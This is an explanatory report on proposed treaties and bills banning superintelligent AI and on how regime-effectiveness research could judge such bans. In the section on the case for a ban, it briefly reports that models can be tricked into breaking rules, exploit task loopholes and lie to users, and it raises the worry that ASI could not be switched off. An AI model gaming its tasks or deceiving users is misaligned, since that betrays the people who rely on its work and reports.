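# Judging whether bans on frontier AI development work, and revising them as the technology changes

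## What the proposed bans would forbid and who would oversee them

A ban on frontier AI development is a rule in a treaty or national law that forbids developing AI beyond a stated limit. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. As of December 2026, no state has such a ban in force. The most detailed drafts are a model treaty from a Californian research institute, a bill in the British parliament and a bill in the US Congress.

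All the proposed bans target artificial superintelligence (ASI), loosely defined as AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. A law that banned only finished ASI would apply too late, because the worry is that people could no longer switch it off. So each proposal also restricts steps toward building it, and most of the detail concerns those steps.

A model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numerical weights until the model performs well on a large body of data. Post-training is a further round in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. Engineers measure the size of both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training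 run needs monitoring or becomes illegal.

Drafters can use two broad kinds of rule. Criminalisation makes the forbidden development an offence, so that prosecutors can charge the people or companies responsible. Prevention measures make that development harder to carry out, such as a register of who rents large numbers of AI chips, a licence for large training runs, or export controls. A state could adopt either kind without the other. The texts below combine them in different proportions.

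### The MIRI draft treaty

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to postpone it, potentially for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. They aim to halt development well before ASI, stopping short of AI that can automate AI research, because they think such systems might produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

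The main numerical rules are these:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP are illegal.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring; smaller ones need neither.
- Owners must declare any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, the H100 being an Nvidia chip that serves as the unit of account.

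An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and real training runs get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold fairly quickly, but a full-scale illegal training run on it would be very slow.

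These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download either model. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The argument for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that a threshold set too high does far more damage than one set too low. A fixed limit also becomes looser every year because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2030 would probably be a good deal more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

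For that reason, the draft restricts research as well as computation. It covers work on algorithms that leads towards ASI and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. An example of the second kind would be a method for spreading a large training run across thousands of ordinary computers. States would enforce these restrictions through sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If those failed, they would disrupt the offending project.

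An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Other states could join the coalition, and powerful ones might in time get a seat on the Council, but only a small number of governments would have a say over changes, so that the rules, including the thresholds, can be updated quickly. The drawback is that most member states would have little part in setting the rules they live under.

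The pairing of the United States and China is based on an estimate of how soon others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, they might gain a couple of years.

### The British and American bills

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the extinction risk from AI, wrote the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the introduction by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives a definition of the banned system that differs by one word from the one in ControlAI's earlier published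 draft. The details that follow are from that draft, and the bill before Parliament may differ from it elsewhere.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is, so it could cover a narrow system that is exceptionally good at sabotage but would exclude a harmless one that is brilliant at mathematics.

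The next tier down covers three kinds of precursor. Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and ministers must list computing power as one. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close: attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similarly dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. The only precursor accelerant named is automated AI research and development, which would include an AI that chose its own experiments to improve other AIs, but not one that carried out a plan a person had approved at every stage.

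The offences cover work that falls well short of building ASI. Anyone who intentionally works to develop ASI commits an offence, as does anyone who acts with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop ASI, and neither good intentions nor compliance with an industry code is a defence. Intentional work on automated AI research is a separate offence. All of these offences carry up to life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court must also order the model to be forfeited and, as a rule, destroyed.

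Besides the offences, the draft contains a substantial set of prevention measures. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much, and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding precursor skills. Inspectors could enter business premises and test the systems they found there. The draft contains no figures in FLOP; ministers would set them later by regulation. Activities carried out wholly outside the UK would not be an offence.

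The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its definition of superintelligence has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from when they announced the plan on 3 September, described systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That might well have included models already on the market. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, the definition covered an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

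The same system could therefore be banned as superintelligent under one text and lawful under another. A system better than people at most but not all things would meet the American definition but not MIRI's. Whether it met the British definition would depend on what it could do to the army and the police.

The US bill also has a lower tier. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. It would also pause advanced AI development, generally meaning systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, according to The Standard's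 *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The threshold is ten times MIRI's limit and serves a different purpose, since developers could exceed it after the pause with the department's approval. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds MIRI's limit but falls well below the US threshold.

People who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this includes losing authorisation to operate and forfeiting assets connected with the violation.

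Of the three texts, only the MIRI draft creates an international oversight body. The Home Secretary would run the British scheme, and the new department would run the American one. Both bills require their governments to pursue an international agreement, and the British bill also requires a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Neither bill specifies who would judge whether other countries were complying with the agreement.

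### Where governments stand

The British government will not support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day the bill was introduced, that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is looking at narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government help. Sobel has written about the bill more as a way to force the issue, and points out that the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. He is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a looser demand than a ban.

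The U.S. Senate bill (S. 5493) and House bill (H.R. 10538) are both in committee. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. He also promised to "only encourage superintelligence", although he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order under which developers may share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

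The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and at least one of the bill's original backers, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, wants it at the top of the party's agenda. The bill's chances have improved, but probably not by much. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and overriding a presidential veto would then take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

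Governments are discussing international oversight of AI more than they were a year ago. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which would make up MIRI's Executive Council, did not sign.

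### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved easier problems. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick current models into breaking their rules, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. A mistake with a much more capable system might be impossible to reverse. Supporters also argue that a company cannot solve this by stopping on its own, because its rivals would carry on, so governments have to impose a limit on everyone. The probability of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey cited in the MIRI draft, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI's team considers even 10% far beyond the risk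 governments accept from, say, nuclear power.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, called the American bill "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Other opponents fear that a ban would hand the lead to China. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI takes the danger seriously and has called for a verifiable deal between Washington and Beijing, but he told Roll Call that he favours "a more measured approach" than the bill. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through verification and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think continuing the race would be worse.

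Much of this dispute is about how dangerous ASI would be, which no oversight body will settle by inspection, but a good part is about whether a ban would work. The downsides Castro describes begin when the rules take effect, whether or not anyone obeys them, while the benefit comes only if the rules stop development that would otherwise have gone ahead. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if states adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Suppose states adopted a similar treaty and no superintelligence had appeared five years later. The treaty might have prevented it, ASI might have been further off than people feared, or a hidden project might be a few months from finishing, and it would be hard to know which.

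## What it means for a ban to be effective

Political scientists dealt with the same uncertainty long before anyone proposed banning AI. If pollution falls after states sign a treaty against it, the treaty may have caused the fall, or factories may have closed for other reasons. International regimes are the treaties, organisations and settled practices through which states manage a shared problem. Researchers who study them start by separating output, outcome and impact.

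Output means rules and institutions, such as the treaty text, the national laws that put it into force, and a new inspectorate. Outcome means changed behaviour, such as a company cancelling a training run. Impact means a change in the underlying problem, which for an AI ban is the danger from superintelligence. A government can produce a great deal of output with little impact. If Parliament passed Sobel's bill and developers moved their riskiest work abroad, Britain would have new offences and new inspectors, but the danger would be about the same.

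Impact matters most but is the hardest to observe. Helm and Sprinz's *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) therefore judged Europe's acid rain treaties by emissions, which follow fairly directly from the rules and are well documented, whereas a lake may take years to recover. For AI, the equivalent measure would be the amount of forbidden development that takes place, or the time it takes someone to reach a dangerous capability. A ban's effectiveness is then how far it reduces forbidden development below the baseline, which is an estimate of how much would have happened without the ban.

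### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is the simpler matter of whether states and companies do what the rule requires. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that compliance is only a match between a rule and behaviour, whatever the cause. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, the quotas roughly equalled what the industry wanted to catch, so reported compliance was nearly perfect even though the treaties changed almost nothing. When the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states met many of their environmental obligations because factories had stopped running. The same could happen with an AI ban. If investors lost interest in AI a year after the ban took effect, large training runs would stop and every member state would appear to be obeying the ban.

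A rule can also work while people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Raustiala cites Montana, which for a time required only a "reasonable" speed by day. In the first months, the share of drivers going above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Los Angeles has failed federal air standards for decades, yet its bad ozone days fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Similarly, an AI ban would have a real effect despite poor compliance if a few developers secretly trained models slightly above the limit but would otherwise have trained far larger ones.

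Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may mean only that treaties require little, since states choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. Before concluding that rehearsals are useless, one should check whether the orchestra has switched to easier music. For treaties, they measure difficulty by "depth of cooperation", the distance between what a treaty requires and what states would have done anyway. One of their examples is SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was not hard to comply with because it left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

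They also model why it matters how much a treaty demands. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the countries must threaten longer retaliation to deter each other from cheating. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support one much above 37%. The figures depend on the assumptions, but it is plausible that stricter AI treaties would also be harder to enforce. If a treaty set a training threshold higher than anything developers planned to reach, it would get perfect compliance on its first day without enforcement. MIRI's draft would require governments and companies to abandon work that they think will bring wealth and military power, so good behaviour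 under undemanding treaties is weak evidence that states would obey it.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes take the opposing view, and their main article, published three years before this attack, already answers much of it. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that states usually mean to keep their agreements, and that when they fall short, it is often because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or expertise, or large changes take time. It therefore recommends relying on help, openness and persuasion more than on punishment. Chayes and Chayes recognise that compliance and effectiveness can diverge, and give the whaling quotas as an example. But they consider compliance "a fair first approximation" to effectiveness, because negotiators normally write treaties to bring about behaviour that will ease the problem.

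They also reply that a treaty can start shallow and get deeper. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required little beyond cooperation in research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required states to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to eliminate them.

For an AI ban, both accounts are probably right about different violators. A university that forgets to declare a cluster of twenty H100s needs a reminder and perhaps some help with the forms. A government running a secret superintelligence project is violating the treaty deliberately. Even *On Compliance* predicts that security treaties will demand stricter compliance than others, because each party stakes so much on the rest complying. An AI ban belongs with the security treaties, and the violations that matter most are the deliberate ones that Downs and colleagues had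 in mind. Starting with shallow commitments is also riskier here than it was with ozone, since a dangerous system might arrive before the rules are tightened.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a ban's output, such as rules and members, can far exceed its outcome, the change in what states do. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing and using nuclear weapons, and has been in force since January 2021. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the treaty has 75 parties, and all nine states that have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them stayed away.

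The nuclear weapons ban treaty has produced substantial output: a comprehensive prohibition, 75 ratifications and another 26 signatures. Compliance is easy because no party had a nuclear arsenal to give up when the treaty took effect. But more than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the treaty's first review conference that he expected the total to grow (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February with nothing to replace it.

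The ban may still have had an effect. Arsenals might have grown faster without it, and changes in how people think about nuclear weapons could take more than five years to influence the governments that own them. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already had an impact on the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just widened its compensation for test victims. The timing is consistent with her explanation but could be a coincidence, and neither step reduces the number of warheads. The conference itself agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, which may do real good but is separate from disarmament. Member states also stressed the need for wider membership and progress towards a way of verifying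 disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

An AI treaty could end up in the same position, with dozens of members, regular conferences and full compliance, while all the frontier developers worked in countries that had not joined. A body that assessed only the treaty's members would then report success. Helm and Sprinz avoid this error by counting every country that contributes to the problem, whether or not it signed.

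### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

Their method, developed alongside work by the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, is now called the Oslo-Potsdam solution. It places actual performance on a scale between what would have happened with no regime and what a perfect regime would have achieved:

E = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

A score of 0 means that the regime made no difference, and 1 means that it achieved everything it could have.

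Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, states agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions fell by 49% across the 25 countries that Helm and Sprinz studied, some of which never signed. Experts from governments, environmental groups and universities estimated, on average, that emissions would have fallen by 41% without the protocol. Helm and Sprinz calculated that the best joint policy, weighing the cost of cleaner industry against the damage from pollution, would have cut emissions by 62%. By these estimates, the protocol accounted for 8 of a possible 21 percentage points, and they report a score of 0.39. The score for nitrogen oxides was 0.31, but its baseline was weaker because it came from a single expert.

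Using the treaty's own target as the optimum would have let negotiators guarantee a good score by setting an easy target, which is the shallow-treaty problem again.

For an AI ban, the quantity could be the number of months, counted from the day the ban takes effect, until someone somewhere has a dangerous capability. Suppose analysts think it would take 24 months with no ban and 120 with a perfect one, and estimate 48 under the ban as it operates. All three figures are invented. Then

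E = (48 − 24) / (120 − 24) = 24 / 96 = 0.25

If a ban delays a capability by two years and a perfect ban would have delayed it by eight, the ban scores one quarter, the actual delay divided by the longest possible one. This measure works only if the longest possible delay is finite, because if a perfect ban would postpone the capability forever, every real ban would score zero.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the result:

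| Months with no ban | Months under the actual ban | Months under a perfect ban | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | 120 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 48 | 120 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 48 | 120 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 48 | 240 | 0.11 |

The acid rain scores were sensitive in the same way. When Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises in a straight line with pollution, instead of faster and faster, the calculated optimum moved. The scores dropped from 0.39 to 0.24 for sulphur and from 0.31 to 0.11 for nitrogen oxides, even though emissions were the same.

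### Where the measure breaks down for AI

With acid rain, one of the three numbers in the score was measured. With AI, all three are estimates until the capability arrives, and by then it is too late for the score to be useful. The baseline is the least reliable of the three because nobody can observe the world without the ban. Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, had already objected that even the environmental baselines were unreliable. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), concede much of this but reply that nobody has offered anything better, and that any claim about a treaty's effects relies on a baseline, whether or not the analyst states it.

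They also suggest two ways of coping with the problem. Analysts can report a range of baselines instead of a single figure, and they can focus on the direction of change. If an estimate is wrong by about the same amount before and after a rule change, the comparison between the two dates may still be sound. An oversight body could then use it to judge whether a new inspection rule had helped. The comparison fails if the error changes, for instance because algorithmic progress sped up unnoticed between the two assessments.

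Grundig (2012) argues in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* that the standard formula also deals inadequately with time. In the AI example, the worlds with and without the ban look the same for the first 24 months, because nobody has the dangerous capability in either. Some months of delay also matter more than others. If researchers need 60 months to learn how to control such a system, a ban that lasts 48 months leaves them without a solution, while one that lasts 61 may be enough. The formula scores those two bans at 0.25 and 0.39, which badly understates the difference.

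Sulphur treaties can also tolerate some cheating. If one country in ten ignores the rules, the lakes still receive less acid. But a single superintelligence project might defeat the entire purpose of an AI ban, however many others had stopped. Suppose that twenty organisations could build a dangerous system, and that each has a 98% chance of obeying the ban in any given year. Average compliance is 98%, but if their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one breaks the ban is about 33% in the first year and 87% over five years. Measuring the time until anyone builds a dangerous system captures this risk, unlike a count of total training. However, that measure depends on the most secretive project in the world, which analysts know least about.

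A long period without ASI is also poor evidence that a ban works. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: the ban works, it is unnecessary, or it is failing and a violator has an 80% chance of building ASI within five years. After five years without ASI, the probability that the ban is failing drops to about 9%, and the other two rise to about 45% each. That is a reason to worry less, but it doesn't help distinguish a ban that works from one that was never needed. To tell those apart, the oversight body would need evidence about what developers could and would have built without the ban, from sources such as forecasts, tests and intercepted projects.

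### Displacement and other costs

Even a trustworthy score would leave out much of what governments need to know. According to Hovi and colleagues, Young objected that a regime could do more harm than good and still be scored as highly effective, because the formula counts only progress on the problem the regime was meant to address. They defend the narrow measure as simpler and easier for critics to check, but agree that researchers should consider adding other effects later. That is reasonable for scholars comparing treaties, but an oversight body advising governments on whether to keep a ban can't postpone considering its harms in the same way.

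Displacement, meaning development that moves to places outside the ban, makes a ban less effective. If member states give up 100 large training runs a year and 30 of them reappear in non-member states, the ban has prevented 70. Even that may overstate the benefit, since the other 30 now take place where inspectors cannot go. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that the NATO countries and China have signed but some less capable states have not. One of those states then obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a country could build its first between two annual reports. The offences in the British draft bill would not cover such a project.

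Lost research is harder to count. Under MIRI's limits, a team that wanted to train a large model for drug discovery might need permission or find the work illegal, and much of the loss would be projects that nobody proposed. Estimating that loss requires a separate baseline, which has the same problems. An oversight body could at least record how many applications regulators refuse, how long approvals take and which researchers move abroad. Supporters of a ban have no reason to resist this, because a rule that blocks harmless work without slowing dangerous work fails by their own standards.

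Surveillance takes money and reduces privacy even when it finds nothing. A budget can include inspectors' salaries and the time companies spend keeping records, but not the loss of privacy or the risk that a government uses those records to watch its critics. Months of delay, abandoned research and lost privacy have no common unit, so assessors should list them separately and leave the trade-off to politicians. Combining them into a single index would obscure that trade-off, because it would be built into the weights.

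### Goodhart's law

Whatever an oversight body measures, measuring it will change what people do. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An indicator is useful because it normally changes along with something harder to observe. When rewards and penalties depend on the indicator, people look for the easiest way to change it, which often leaves what it was meant to track unchanged.

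Some governments appear to comply with a rule by lying. Compliance with whaling quotas was nearly perfect on paper, but Raustiala notes later evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch figures and may have gone far over its quota. Other governments obey the letter of a rule but evade its purpose. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steel producers wanted protection from Japanese competition, US government lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese companies "voluntarily" limited their own sales, without an official quota.

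A training threshold can be gamed in the same way. Training computation is a rough sign of what a model can do partly because developers have had little reason to disguise it. Once 10^24 FLOP became the legal limit, they would have a strong reason to stay just below it and improve their models through better algorithms or more computation each time someone uses the model. The recorded size of training runs would fall, but capability would fall by less or not at all. Arrest figures would also become less informative if prosecutors pursued small, easy cases to appear active.

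Finke sees the same pressure on the rules for ending a ban. Companies with money at stake would work hard to meet whatever condition lifts the restrictions, whether or not that made AI safer, while other groups might try to keep the ban after the danger had passed.

Some indicators are harder to game. From 1954, oil pollution rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. In 1978 regulators began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which keep the water from mixing with oil and which an inspector can see in port. Chayes and Chayes report nearly full compliance with the new standard. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day.

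The closest equivalent to a ballast tank in AI is probably the chip. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. An oversight body would therefore need several indicators that are difficult to manipulate all at once, and would have to replace them as developers adapted. It could also keep some of its tests secret, as examiners do, although states facing penalties would want to know exactly how it had judged them.

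## What laws, prosecutions and peer reviews show

An oversight body can easily find out whether a country has passed a ban, because legislatures publish their statutes. With a little more effort, the body can learn what penalties the country has set, whether it pays anyone to enforce them, how many cases prosecutors have opened and how many ended in conviction. International bodies have collected such records for years on corruption, weapons of mass destruction and money laundering.

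### Peer reviews and checklists

The UN Convention against Corruption requires states to criminalize bribery and take measures to prevent it. Governments review one another's performance, starting from a checklist the reviewed country fills in about itself. Slovenia and Poland reviewed Ukraine's criminal law, and Latvia and Paraguay will review its preventive measures, according to Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2026).

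The reviews of criminalisation came first, from 2010 to 2015. The prevention reviews were due to finish in 2020, but governments extended the deadline to June 2026 and aimed to complete only 70% of them by then, according to *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*, a page by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups. UNODC (2023), the UN office that runs the process, counted 82 finished prevention reviews by September 2023. The convention has about 190 parties. The longest reviews took around eight years, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2026). Ukraine was still completing its review checklist in May 2026.

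A new phase starts in 2027, again with criminalisation first and prevention about five years later. Copying that order would be a mistake for an AI ban, because prevention measures are what slow a violator down. Copying the pace would be a bigger mistake, because a country could build 24 frontier data centres one after another during an eight-year review if each took four months, as in the case Finke cites.

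The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee uses a simpler method. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The committee keeps a matrix for each country, with a field for each element of the resolution. Its *1540 Matrices* explains that an "X" means the committee has found evidence of some relevant measure, which may fall short of what the resolution requires. A question mark means that the law a state cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" means that the state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no relevant materials or facilities, and a blank means that the committee has too little information.

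Most of the information in the 1540 Committee's matrices comes from the states themselves, and the committee publishes a matrix only with the state's consent. The committee also warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance, though they do show where laws are missing. At least 140 states had prohibiting legislation by 2011, up from 65 in 2006, according to the committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011).

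An AI oversight body could probably compile a similar matrix within months, with fields for each offence, the training threshold, the chip register and so on. It would also need to record the wording of each law, because existing drafts define superintelligence so differently that two countries could both be marked "X" for banning different things.

### FATF's two sets of scores

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, also checks whether countries use their laws. Experts from several governments assess a country and give it two sets of ratings:

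- Technical compliance has 40 ratings, one for each FATF recommendation. Assessors examine the country's laws, powers and institutions and rate each item compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
- Effectiveness has 11 ratings, one for each result that a good system should achieve, such as prosecuting money launderers. The grades are high, substantial, moderate and low, and the country has to demonstrate results that fit the risks it faces.

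FATF's "effectiveness" ratings measure how well the authorities do their work. Assessors don't estimate how much money criminals would have laundered without the rules, so the ratings have no baseline. High effectiveness ratings are still much harder to earn than high ratings for passing laws. FATF (2022) compared the two sets of ratings for the 120 jurisdictions it and its regional partner bodies had assessed by the end of 2021. The table gives the share of ratings in the top two grades.

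| | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance, average | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Effectiveness, average | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Effectiveness in prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% | 9% |
| Effectiveness in confiscating criminal proceeds | 39% | 12% | 19% |

Part of the gap comes from timing. FATF raises a country's technical ratings when it fixes its laws, whereas the effectiveness ratings in this comparison all date from the original assessment. For the recommendation on assessing risk, these updates alone raised the share of countries with a good technical rating from about half to 75%. But the gap in prosecution is too wide for timing to explain. Nearly 85% of jurisdictions had the laws and agencies they needed to pursue money launderers, and only 9% were pursuing them well.

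Some countries also prepare for the examination. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had finished their national risk assessment in the year before the assessors visited. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws.

More recent figures show much the same problem. By 2022, 90% of jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime as FATF requires. Yet nearly 70% have major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting it, according to a 2025 FATF study described in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. A new round of assessments has begun, and FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings under the 2022 Methodology* (2026) listed seven countries by late May. On the first six outcomes, which do not include prosecution, these countries earned one of the top two grades in 24 of 42 ratings (57%). Latvia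 and Singapore each did so on five of the six outcomes, and Belgium on one. The 57% is higher than the old average, but seven countries, most of them rich, are too few to show a trend.

FATF's separate scores are probably the feature most worth copying for AI. A state would get one mark for having a chip register in law and another for showing that the register matches the chips in its data centres. These assessments take a lot of work. FATF and its partners needed about eight years to assess 120 jurisdictions, so an AI body could start with the dozen or so countries that have most of the chips.

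### Grading countries on human trafficking

Assessment can also change what governments do. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. Poor grades have rarely led to sanctions, so most of the pressure comes from embarrassment.

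Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, tested whether the grades led countries to criminalise trafficking. They counted only laws that covered every form of sex and labour trafficking and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Their data ran from 2000 to 2011, and their main models included up to 160 countries, 107 of which criminalised trafficking. They estimated how a country's chance of passing such a law in a given year changed once the department had graded it, using a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

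Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise in any given year as countries outside it. Watch list countries were 4.6 to 4.9 times as likely, and Tier 3 countries were 7.2 to 8.2 times as likely. Even Tier 1 countries were 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their grade. A first demotion to the watch list or below roughly doubled the chance of criminalising by the third year. US aid on its own made little difference.

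Kelley and Simmons make a good case that the State Department's report prompted countries to legislate, though they accept that statistics of this kind cannot establish cause definitively. The department may have picked countries that were about to legislate anyway, but Kelley and Simmons found that it mostly included countries in its report if they had serious trafficking and enough information to grade. The countries with the worst grades tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which ought to have made them slower to act. The main results also held when the researchers left out EU members or the report's first four years.

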